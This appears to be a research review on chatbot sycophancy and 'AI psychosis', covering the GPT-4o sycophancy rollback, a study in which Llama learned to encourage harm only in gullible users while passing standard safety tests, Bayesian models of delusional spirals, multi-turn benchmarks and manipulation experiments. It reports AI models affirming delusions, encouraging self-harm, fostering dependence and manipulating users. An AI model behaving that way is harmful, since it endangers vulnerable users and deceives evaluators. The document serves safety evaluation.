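The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the formula above, the main signal had kept *d* low and the new one probably raised it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's statement from that April, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

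Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and went ahead because of the positive results. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The withdrawn version also can't explain every case from that spring, because Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks began the conversations that misled them in May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier GPT-4o. The tendency existed before the update, which made it much more obvious, and it remained after the rollback.

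### Small models that learn whom to please

Most users probably don't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves, and their feedback might outweigh that of the few who do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model that its maker had already trained for safety. In one setting, a user told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as misusing drugs, and gave good feedback if the chatbot supported the idea. The researchers trained the model on the feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

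At first the model gave sound advice, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful behaviour. Sometimes it also advised the user how to carry it out, which moved it from agreement (step 1) to practical help (step 3) on the four-step scale. A developer who rewards approval therefore has no reason to expect the effect to stop at affirmation.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harm in the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It could distinguish the two groups by their background notes, which described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the two groups' notes differed in other ways.

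Standard tests did not detect the behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to stop the behaviour and could improve the test scores, which would give an assessor false confidence.

In this study, another language model produced the feedback instead of real people, each conversation lasted only one or two turns, and the researchers assumed that some users reward harmful encouragement. The results show that a small model can learn to pick out such users if they exist, but not that any commercial chatbot has done so. Problem behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to one model.

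### How agreement changes a belief

A common explanation of delusional spirals is that the people in them reasoned badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether someone who reasons perfectly could also end up in one. Their mathematical model has a user who is unsure which of two views is right, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps:

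1. The user voices one of the two views, in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true view and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks a fact that supports the view the user has just voiced, or invents one.
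4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Bayes' rule compares how likely the reported fact would be under each view. A fact that supports the false view would turn up with probability 3/5 if that view were right and 2/5 if it were wrong. Each such message therefore changes the odds she gives to the false view as follows:

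new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A fact that supports the true view divides the odds by 1.5, so only the net number of affirmations matters. A user who starts with 50% confidence in the false view has odds of 1. After 12 net affirmations, her odds are 1.5¹² ≈ 130, which is a confidence of over 99%. A user who starts at 1% has odds of 1/99 and needs 23 net affirmations to pass 99%, because 1.5²³ ÷ 99 ≈ 113.

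The second figure shows how few messages are needed, but not how likely a user is to send them. A user who is 1% confident in the false view voices it in only one of every hundred rounds, and in the others a sycophantic chatbot affirms the true view. To be convinced in so few messages, she would have to keep raising an idea she hardly believes. People do this with thoughts that frighten them, but the model doesn't include fear.

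The chatbot in this model supports whichever view she has just voiced, without aiming to convince her of anything. The danger comes from a feedback loop in which each affirmation of the false view makes her more likely to voice it again, and the chatbot then affirms it again.

### Misleading someone with true facts

Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that never invents anything. It can still choose which of its two facts to report, and it needs only one that suits the user. When she voices the false view, the chance that at least one fact supports it is:

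1 − (3/5)² = 64%

An impartial chatbot would report a fact that supports the false view only 40% of the time. As with choosing among drafts, having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them agrees. Someone who checked each message for accuracy would find no errors.

The same selection helps a user who leans the right way. When she voices the true view, the chatbot finds a supporting fact 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an impartial one. The two effects balance at the confidence *p* in the false view where:

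*p* × (0.64 − 0.36) = (1 − *p*) × (0.84 − 0.16)

This gives *p* ≈ 71%. If the chatbot always selects facts to please its users, those below that level drift towards the truth on average, and those above it drift further away. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot is therefore most dangerous to someone who already mostly believes something false, as Stein-Erik Soelberg apparently did when he asked ChatGPT about his mother.

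*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the chatbot supplies examples that fit the user's hypothesis. The user becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy they tested. The levels ranged from a chatbot that never chose its replies to please the user to one that always did. Every user started out 50% confident in the false view, and the researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if that confidence ever reached 99%. They also simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies, and adjusted their trust to match.

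| Chatbot | Trusting user | Warned user |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent facts | Spirals rise from almost none to half of all conversations as sycophancy rises | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Reports only true facts | Fewer spirals than with invented facts, but a clear increase even at 10% sycophancy | Fewer than for trusting users, but a clear increase from 20% sycophancy upwards |

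The trusting user's rate of false certainty reaches half because a sycophantic chatbot that always invents its facts gives her no information about the real world. She becomes certain of whichever view she voiced first, which is false half the time. A chatbot that made up facts at random also misled trusting users, but less often than a sycophantic one at every level tested.

Warnings helped, but more with some chatbots than others. When the chatbot could invent facts, warned users did worst if it was sycophantic only part of the time. A user soon notices if such a chatbot nearly always agrees, and stops treating its replies as evidence. But if it agrees to please her in only half of its replies, she keeps listening because the other half still carry real information. With the truthful chatbot, spirals kept becoming more common as it became more sycophantic. Warned users also spiralled more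 often with it than with the one that could invent facts, probably because selected facts look more like ordinary evidence. A notice about sycophancy may therefore not be enough to protect people.

The rates are not forecasts, because the researchers chose the 2/5, the 3/5 and the starting confidence arbitrarily, and users who start out more confident in the truth spiral less often. When the researchers changed the numbers, more sycophancy still produced more spirals among trusting users.

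### What the model leaves out

In the model, the user treats every message as new evidence. Real chatbots often repeat themselves, as the grading in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* showed. Twelve versions of one compliment provide about as much evidence as one, and an ideal reasoner who recognised the repetition would barely change her mind. The calculation of 12 affirmations therefore applies best to someone who doesn't notice the repetition, perhaps because she is exhausted or the chatbot keeps adding new details.

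Many people also discount flattery. In studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some participants took a chatbot less seriously once they saw that it always agreed, as they would a human "yes man". Others noticed and didn't mind. Suspicion doesn't always protect people, since Torres and Brooks both suspected at some point that ChatGPT was just agreeing with them and carried on anyway.

The simulated user also has nobody else to talk to. In real life, a relative's doubts are evidence too. If one conversation with a trusted friend divided her odds by 10, it would cancel almost six affirmations. Isolation is dangerous partly because it removes this opposing evidence. The model also leaves out mood and lost sleep.

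A person can also be certain of something without acting on it. Morrin points out that some patients with bizarre ideas pose no risk to anyone, while the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. A simulated user who reaches 99% certainty has a false belief but has not yet come to harm.

The model's biggest gap concerns suicide. It covers questions with a true and a false answer, such as whether vaccines are safe or whether a mother is a spy, so it fits Soelberg and Brooks fairly well. In the cases of Zane Shamblin and Michael Lines, ChatGPT allegedly endorsed a decision, which isn't true or false. The model might explain how someone comes to believe that nobody would miss him, but not how approval makes it easier to act.

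### The psychiatric account

Psychiatrists have described a similar loop in terms of emotion and attachment. Dohnány and colleagues argue that people tend to favour information that fits their beliefs and to reason towards comforting conclusions. These habits affect the chatbot first through the raters whose judgements train it, and then through the user who chooses to keep talking to it. As the user confides more, the chatbot comes to seem like a friend, which makes its agreement harder to question.

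They also explain why some people are more vulnerable than others. People with psychosis tend to become confident on very little evidence, which in Chandra's model would be like multiplying the odds by more than 1.5 each time. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so lose contact with people who might have disagreed with them.

To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with varying degrees of paranoia and another play the chatbot. The two discussed why the user's colleagues had not invited the user to lunch. Across 300 short conversations, paranoia on either side predicted more paranoia in the other side's next message. But the same model played both parts and rated the paranoia, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce it. The experiment shows that GPT-4o-mini can produce such a loop,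 but it provides little evidence about human minds.

Real conversations provide better evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* compared two statistical models of the chat logs of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. In one model, the chatbot only echoed the user. In the other, its delusional messages could also make the user's later messages more likely to be delusional. The second model fitted the logs much better. The user influenced the chatbot more strongly than the chatbot influenced the user, but the user's influence halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence lasted nearly twice as long.

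This still doesn't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. The method shows only that one message helps to predict another, and something else, such as a sleepless night, could make both more delusional. Human raters also disagreed with the automated labeller on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. And nearly everyone in the sample came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, or from contacts in the media, so the logs don't show how often people dismiss the same replies.

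The logs suggest that Chandra's model is too mild in one respect. Its chatbot responds only to the view the user has just voiced, so it would switch sides as soon as she began to doubt. Real chatbots may not switch, because they also tend to stay consistent with their own earlier replies. In the logs, the influence of those replies took about two and a half turns to halve.

Dupré's (2026) *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* describes a later hypothesis, the "amplification spiral", in which sycophancy is most dangerous when the chatbot also copies the user's way of speaking and tailors its replies closely to them. Kashmir Life's *Beware, AI Chatbots Create 'Amplification Spiral' that Could Trigger 'AI Psychosis'* reports that the researchers stress that this is a hypothesis and that no reported case has established cause.

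### How much skill this takes

To keep the loop going, a chatbot has to detect the user's view and write fluent text supporting it. Detecting the view is usually easy because the user has just stated it. A six-billion-parameter model from 2021 could write the supporting text. The chatbot doesn't need a plan, specialist knowledge or better arguments than the user's own. It also doesn't need to find true supporting facts if it can invent supporting claims.

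ELIZA fell just short of this because its questions gave users nothing they could treat as evidence. Scripted bots that misunderstand the user would have the same problem.

A more capable chatbot could still make each affirmation more convincing, as may have happened with Brooks. In Chandra's model, that would mean a multiplier larger than 1.5. Dohnány and colleagues also cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which people changed their answers more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Thinking it was conscious had less effect. This counts against the idea that attachment alone explains why people change their beliefs.

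But a weaker chatbot can make up for this with time. If each affirmation multiplied the odds a user gives a belief by 3, her confidence would rise from 50% to over 99% in five messages. If it multiplied them by only 1.1, she would need 49 messages. Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika companion exchanged more than 200 messages a day.

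## Test the model over long conversations

In the simulations of delusional spirals, each reply shifted the user's beliefs only a little, and the danger came from repetition. So a tester who sends a chatbot one worrying message and scores the answer could pass a model that would agree with the same person every night for a month. Testing for harmful affirmation takes a whole conversation, and the tester has to decide who plays the user, how long the conversation lasts, which behaviours to count and who counts them.

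### What a single question misses

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The imaginary sender is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He starts with mildly odd experiences and gradually becomes psychotic, and the AI becomes part of his delusions. Four psychology students rated every reply on a scale from naive engagement to settled recognition that the user was unwell.

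The ratings depended heavily on the day of the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the conversation as a clinical problem on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four other models never did. One of those four, DeepSeek-V3, mentioned professional help once, on day 3, and a tester who saw only that reply would have passed it. Reacting early can also be a mistake, and the researchers thought Claude Haiku 4.5 had treated a mild problem as a medical one too soon.

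An average score can hide a model's worst moment in a conversation. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations of ten turns each. GPT-4o averaged 8.4 out of 10 for detecting a crisis. But in a conversation about a child's self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 in the early turns, when the child was first disclosing the self-harm. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8 in the same conversation.

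Testing with a single question also leaves out how the user reacts to the answer. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, then copied each conversation at a key point and continued the copies with different replies from the teenager. Chatbots failed to address emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager turned down outside help than when the teenager accepted it. When the teenager pushed back against a limit, chatbots overstepped in diagnosing mental illness 11.8 points more often. A test that stopped at the chatbot's first refusal would have missed these increases.

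### How DelusionEval works

Moore and colleagues avoided having to invent a user by replaying the logs of 18 harmed users. Their test, DelusionEval, works like this:

1. The researchers cut the logs into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages and kept 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours.
2. At each of the user's messages, the tested model receives the stretch up to that point and writes a reply.
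3. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores from 0 to 10 how strongly the reply shows the behaviour. Each behaviour has its own cutoff, and a score at or above it counts as a yes.
4. The test discards the reply. At the next message, the tested model sees what the original chatbot wrote instead.

A model's rate for a behaviour is the share of its replies that count as showing that behaviour. The 16 behaviours fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusion, relationship, facilitating harm and discouraging harm.

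The group figures can mislead. Delusional replies fell from about 50% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4, but this group covers four behaviours, including claims to be conscious and talk about metaphysical themes. Outright endorsement of delusions fell much further, from 36.7% of the relevant replies to 1.2%, while GPT-5.4 still brought up metaphysical themes in 41.1%. The sycophancy group has the opposite problem, because it counts a warm reply to someone celebrating 30 days sober.

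To test the effect of length, the researchers put earlier messages from the same conversation in front of the 20-message stretch. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Because a model might copy the chatbot's earlier behaviour, they also controlled for how often the behaviour had already occurred. Each extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy. A long history seems to weaken a model's protective replies more than it increases flattery.

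The rise to 41.1% needs some caution. The 41.1% figure includes only stretches with 350 messages before them, so the two figures come partly from different conversations. All the self-harm histories also come from six people. The best possible score is probably below 100%, because not every message in a stretch calls for a warning.

### Other ways to build the test

Few researchers have access to real logs. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a scripted test, Psychosis-bench, with 16 scenarios of 12 turns in which a user gradually becomes delusional and then proposes to act on the delusion. The scenarios come in pairs, with the belief and the harmful plan stated openly in one version and hidden in ordinary-sounding requests in the other. All eight models received both versions, and on average they did significantly worse on the hidden one. Scripting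 gives every model the same user messages, but the simulated user can't respond to what the model writes.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user so that the conversation could develop. They built 30 personas from features of 40 published cases and ran each one with and without a delusion, keeping the distress the same. This comparison shows whether a model fails at handling distress in general or only when a delusion is involved. OLMo-3-7B pointed users in crisis towards help in 37.2% of turns when they were not delusional, but in only 8.3% when they were.

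Two studies used simulated users to test companion apps through their public interfaces. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presented the same simulated suicidal crises to Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) gave each persona 40 exchanges of ordinary getting-to-know-you talk with Replika before raising anything risky, since a companion may treat a new account differently from an established one.

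In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited eight of Google's Gemini models with 350 single prompts and no conversations, and had each reply scored for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Whether the model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variation in those scores. This matters for affirmation because a user who wants to hear that he is right often hasn't asked for anything a model could refuse.

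| Test | Who plays the user | Length | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Real people, replayed | Up to 20 messages, more in a side test | 16 behaviours, present or absent |
| Sterna and colleagues | A fixed script | 30 user messages | When the model recognises illness, and what it does |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A fixed script | 12 turns | Confirming delusions, enabling harm, offering help |
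| Aquilina and colleagues | A language model | 16 turns | The same three, plus empathy |
| Liao and colleagues | A language model | 20 turns | Nine harmful and seven protective behaviours |
| Juneja and Lomidze | A language model | Up to 15 turns per scenario | Type of reply, and harmful or not |
| Mock and colleagues | A language model | Up to 20 exchanges | 22 safety criteria |
| Keough | Nobody (single prompts) | One message | Degree of sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal |

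### How far to trust an automated judge

Most of these tests rely on a language model to score the replies, because reading tens of thousands of them by hand would cost too much. Moore and colleagues give the agreement between judge and human raters as a kappa of 0.566. Kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

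A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here the judge and the humans agreed on 77.9% of labels, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 49%:

(0.779 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.57

This is moderate agreement. The figure comes from the earlier chat-log study that developed the scoring method. On the 16 behaviours in DelusionEval, GPT-5.1 had a slightly lower kappa of 0.509.

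The researchers chose the cutoffs to avoid false alarms, so the judge probably misses more cases than it wrongly flags. Missed cases of endorsing delusions make models look safer than they are, while missed cases of discouraging self-harm make them look less safe.

When a behaviour is rare, high agreement with human labels can be weak evidence that a judge detects it. Juneja and Lomidze found that their judge matched human labels for harmful and harmless replies 86.8% of the time, but it labelled only 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. If that share is roughly accurate, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would have been correct about 85% of the time.

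Mock and colleagues report that their judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions concerned whether a safety criterion applied at all. On the 58 replies where one did apply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale similar to kappa. In the companion-app test by Liao and colleagues, six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. The human check in the Gemini audit is weaker still, because Keough was one of the five raters and three others were family members. The judge was also one of the models under test, and it got the best score.

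Human graders don't provide a firm standard either. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants graded the same replies, and the correlation between their scores for individual behaviours was only 0.41. Each assistant agreed more closely with the automated judge than with the other assistant. An assessor can reasonably rely on a drop from 36.7% to 1.2%, but should not rank models that are a few points apart.

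### Does capability predict the result?

Moore and colleagues found no reliable link between harmful agreement and how large a model is, how new it is or how long it reasons before replying. If harmful agreement came from a lack of ability, larger, newer and longer-reasoning models should show less of it. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour in their test, with each family's models listed from smaller to larger within a generation.

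| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.0 | 26.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 14.3 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 53.7 | 20.6 |
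| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 28.1 | 14.0 |

Model size has no consistent effect. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best on delusions and romance. Larger Claude models expressed more romantic interest than smaller ones but endorsed delusions at about the same rate. The larger Gemini 2.5 model endorsed more delusions than the smaller one, while the larger Gemini 3.1 model endorsed about half as many as the smaller 3.1 model. The larger Qwen model was more likely to endorse a delusion but also more likely to discourage self-harm.

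Release date is no better at predicting how often a model endorses delusions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than the earlier 2.5 version. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, and the improvement remained when the researchers left out any one of the 18 participants. But GPT-5.4 is also more capable, and OpenAI had begun to treat sycophancy as a problem by the time it released the model. The comparison can't show which of these explains the improvement.

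More reasoning made little difference. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour fell by 2.6 points, which could be chance. Qwen's visible reasoning shows one way extra reasoning can fail. When a user wanted to travel the world telling people how the chatbot came into being, Qwen reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be conscious in a scientific sense but could be alive within the story. It then told her that this was the mission it was born for.

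Newer models still differ widely. In the test by Mock and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the safety criteria that applied, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4%. These criteria cover much more than agreement, but the gap suggests that an assessor can't infer a model's safety from how new it is.

### Where the tests disagree

The results conflict most over small models. In live conversations run by Aquilina and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B confirmed the user's delusion to some degree in 53–61% of turns, compared with 41% for the larger Llama-3.3-70B and below 5% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. These figures suggest a strong link with capability, but in DelusionEval, Qwen3.5-9B endorsed delusions slightly less often than Claude Haiku 4.5.

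The tests' design may explain part of the difference. In a live conversation, a model that accepts a false belief in turn 5 has to continue from that reply in turn 6. Aquilina and colleagues found that longer runs of unchallenged delusional premises correlated with fewer attempts to get the user help (−0.44). DelusionEval discards each reply, so the model never has to continue from its own earlier answers. The two tests also used different small models, and the researchers suspect that the gap between open and commercial models comes partly from training data. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5.

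Claude Sonnet 4 did best of eight models in Psychosis-bench, but in the 30-day script it was one of four models that never got past naive engagement. In Psychosis-bench, Au Yeung and colleagues scored whether each reply challenged the delusion as the user went from loneliness to a dangerous plan in 12 turns. In the 30-day script, Sterna and colleagues scored whether the model recognised an illness that developed slowly. A model may be good at rejecting an obvious delusion but poor at noticing one that grows a little every day, which is closer to the known cases.

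For Gemini, Keough found that sycophancy rose sharply in the 2.5 generation and fell back in 3.0, and that the larger 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than Flash. DelusionEval's results for the Pro models fit this rise and fall, but its Flash-Lite models got worse. Au Yeung and colleagues found that Flash confirmed delusions slightly more than Pro, scoring 1.34 to Pro's 1.26 on a scale from 0 to 2. With only 16 scenarios per model, that difference is too small to contradict Keough's result.

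The two tests of companion apps produced very different results for Replika. Juneja and Lomidze judged none of its replies harmful in their scenario about active suicidal thoughts. Liao and colleagues counted an average of 18 harmful behaviours per conversation when the simulated user was planning suicide. They could count several behaviours in one reply, and their list includes taking the place of professional care, which a reply can do even if it sounds kind. The tests also used different personas and took place at different times. An assessor who read only one test could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the app.

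Both teams did find that companions were harmful while being supportive. Juneja and Lomidze classed 90.9% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring. When the user expressed an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. Replika told a depressed persona who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." On Character.AI, 35.7% of all replies were harmful.

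### Fluency is a capability too

A good objection to treating harmful agreement as separate from capability is that writing fluently, reading someone's mood and staying in character for weeks are themselves capabilities, which ELIZA lacked. If these skills make agreement dangerous, a capability threshold could include them. A more capable model might be more convincing and keep users talking for longer, but it might also recognise a crisis that a weaker model would miss, so greater capability could increase or reduce the harm overall.

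Some evidence supports the worry about stronger models. In one replayed conversation, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the full GPT-5.4 replied that the user had made it feel what it means to be reset. Romantic interest also rises with model size in the Claude and Qwen families. But newer models aren't always more emotionally skilled. Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini all scored between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy, although many users complained that the newer models felt cold. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to detect an improvement.

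Recognising a crisis does seem to depend partly on how capable the model is. When Aquilina and colleagues told models to check for delusions before replying, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns.

But many models detect the problem and still don't act on it. Qwen3-30B was much better than OLMo at detecting delusions when instructed to look for them, yet it confirmed them in more than half of turns in ordinary conversation. Grok 4.3, a capable general assistant, detected the crisis in 85.0% of the conversations run by Liao and colleagues. It also produced at least five harmful behaviours in 82.5% of its conversations. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and Grok 12.0, compared with 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5.

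Mock and colleagues looked for this gap in the reasoning that some chatbots produce before they reply. When the reasoning didn't identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't plan all the steps the situation required, 58% failed. When it did both, 14% failed. Cases where a model identifies the risk may also be easier, so the benefit of identifying it and planning the steps could be smaller than these rates suggest.

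The best evidence that a model's tendency to agree is partly separate from its ability comes from experiments that change only its instructions. Keough added a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and the average sycophancy score for prompts that demanded praise fell from 3.27 to 1.28. Mock and colleagues told chatbots that the user was a teenager and gave them rules about safety and dependence. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. An instruction can stop a model from encouraging dependence if the model is already able to reply differently, but it is much less effective at making a model detect what the user has only hinted at.

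The tests can't show whether stronger models keep people talking for longer, because the researchers fixed the length of the conversation and a simulated user doesn't lose interest. We can also learn little from them about the earliest companion chatbots. The smallest models tested have seven to nine billion parameters, not many more than the Chai bot, but developers have since become much better at training models of that size. Replika and Character.AI have also changed their models since the early cases. None of these studies separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of feedback. To do that, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data and feedback, then keep the size fixed and change the feedback.

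All the models people use now are fluent enough to agree, so an assessor has to measure the rate of harmful agreement directly.

### Ways a test can mislead

Replaying old conversations can understate or overstate a model's danger. Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on conversations that had mostly come from GPT-4o. It showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals. Some drop was inevitable, since the researchers had picked conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. But the original app may also have had memory and hidden instructions that the replay lacked, in which case the test understates the danger. A replay can also overstate the danger by putting a cautious model in the middle of a romance that it would never have started. The researchers also replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which might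 reveal to a model that it is being tested.

Invented personas limit a test to the problems its designers thought of. Aquilina and colleagues covered beliefs about conscious AI, emotional dependence and spiritual missions, but not persecution, so their results don't directly apply to someone like Stein-Erik Soelberg. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play their users partly because it would stay in role without safety interruptions. Even if a model imitated users perfectly, the test would measure only the chatbot's replies. Experiments with human participants are needed to find out how those replies affect people.

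All of these tests are still too short. Twenty turns is long for a benchmark, but Jaswant Singh Chail and Allan Brooks both talked to their chatbots for far longer.

A chatbot can behave differently in its app than through the developer interface, which lets researchers send thousands of messages automatically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested both with the same 14 opening situations and 20 turns per conversation. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as in the app, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the app, though the difference was smaller. Because the difference varies between models, an assessor can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment and has to test the app itself. The paper's app tests used temporary chats, which kept one conversation from affecting the next, so the results leave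 out the effects of memory, which many users have switched on.

A result can also go out of date without anyone announcing a change. When the same researchers retested a model through one developer interface two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed, although its name was the same. An assessor should record the date and exact model version for every test, and repeat the test after each update.

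## Measure the effect on people

A test of GPT-4o's replies can show that it endorses delusions in more than a third of the messages where it has the opportunity, but not whether anyone believes those replies. Finding that out means measuring efficacy, which is how much a model's behaviour changes what people believe or do. Researchers have measured it with controlled experiments, which can establish cause but have to be safe for participants. They have also studied the records of people who were already harmed, which show what happened to them but not why.

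### Manipulative replies and changed minds

Google DeepMind ran the largest of these experiments. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine studies covering public policy, personal finance and health. Participants rated their view of a question from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated it again. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three ways to learn:

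- cards with arguments that favoured one side
- a conversation with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side but instructions not to deceive them
- the same kind of conversation, with instructions to use manipulative tactics such as fear and guilt

Participants then made decisions that seemed real, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus payment.

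The researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies. In those, 30.3% of replies were manipulative when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two versions changed people's views or actions on policy. Both versions did better than the cards on most measures.

Results on the other topics were mixed. In finance, the manipulative version strengthened people's existing views more often than the other version did, but it was no better at reversing views or getting people to invest their bonus. In health, it reversed more views.

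Individual tactics didn't follow a simple pattern either. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting.

An assessor who tests only the model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger. A developer might cut manipulative replies by two-thirds, yet people might change their minds just as often because the remaining ordinary arguments are persuasive enough. Cutting affirming replies may likewise leave the effect on users unchanged. The fall in endorsed delusions from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 shows that the model's behaviour improved, but it doesn't show how much safer users are.

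Tests of the model are still useful. Both versions of Gemini tried to persuade the participant and differed only in their tactics, so a model that didn't try to persuade would probably have less effect. Failing to find a difference between two versions also doesn't prove that they are equally effective.

One of the study's measures comes close to measuring the effect of agreement. The researchers counted a view as strengthened if the participant started neutral or already leaning the way the model argued, and then moved further that way. In finance, both versions of the chatbot strengthened views more often than the cards did. In health, the version without manipulative instructions did so less often than the cards. So taking someone's side can make them more certain, but how much seems to depend on the subject.

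Results also differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because results vary so much between countries and topics, a result about investments may not apply to delusions. Akbulut and colleagues name mental health, companionship and romance as areas that still need study. In DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

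A larger model isn't necessarily more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues review experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts the replies contained, and much less on the model's size or on tailoring the message to the person. A developer can train or instruct a model to use more facts without making it bigger, so size is a poor guide to this danger. But persuasion through facts is different from relational influence, since a chatbot that tells a man every night that he is right may offer him hardly any facts.

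### One conversation about a quarrel

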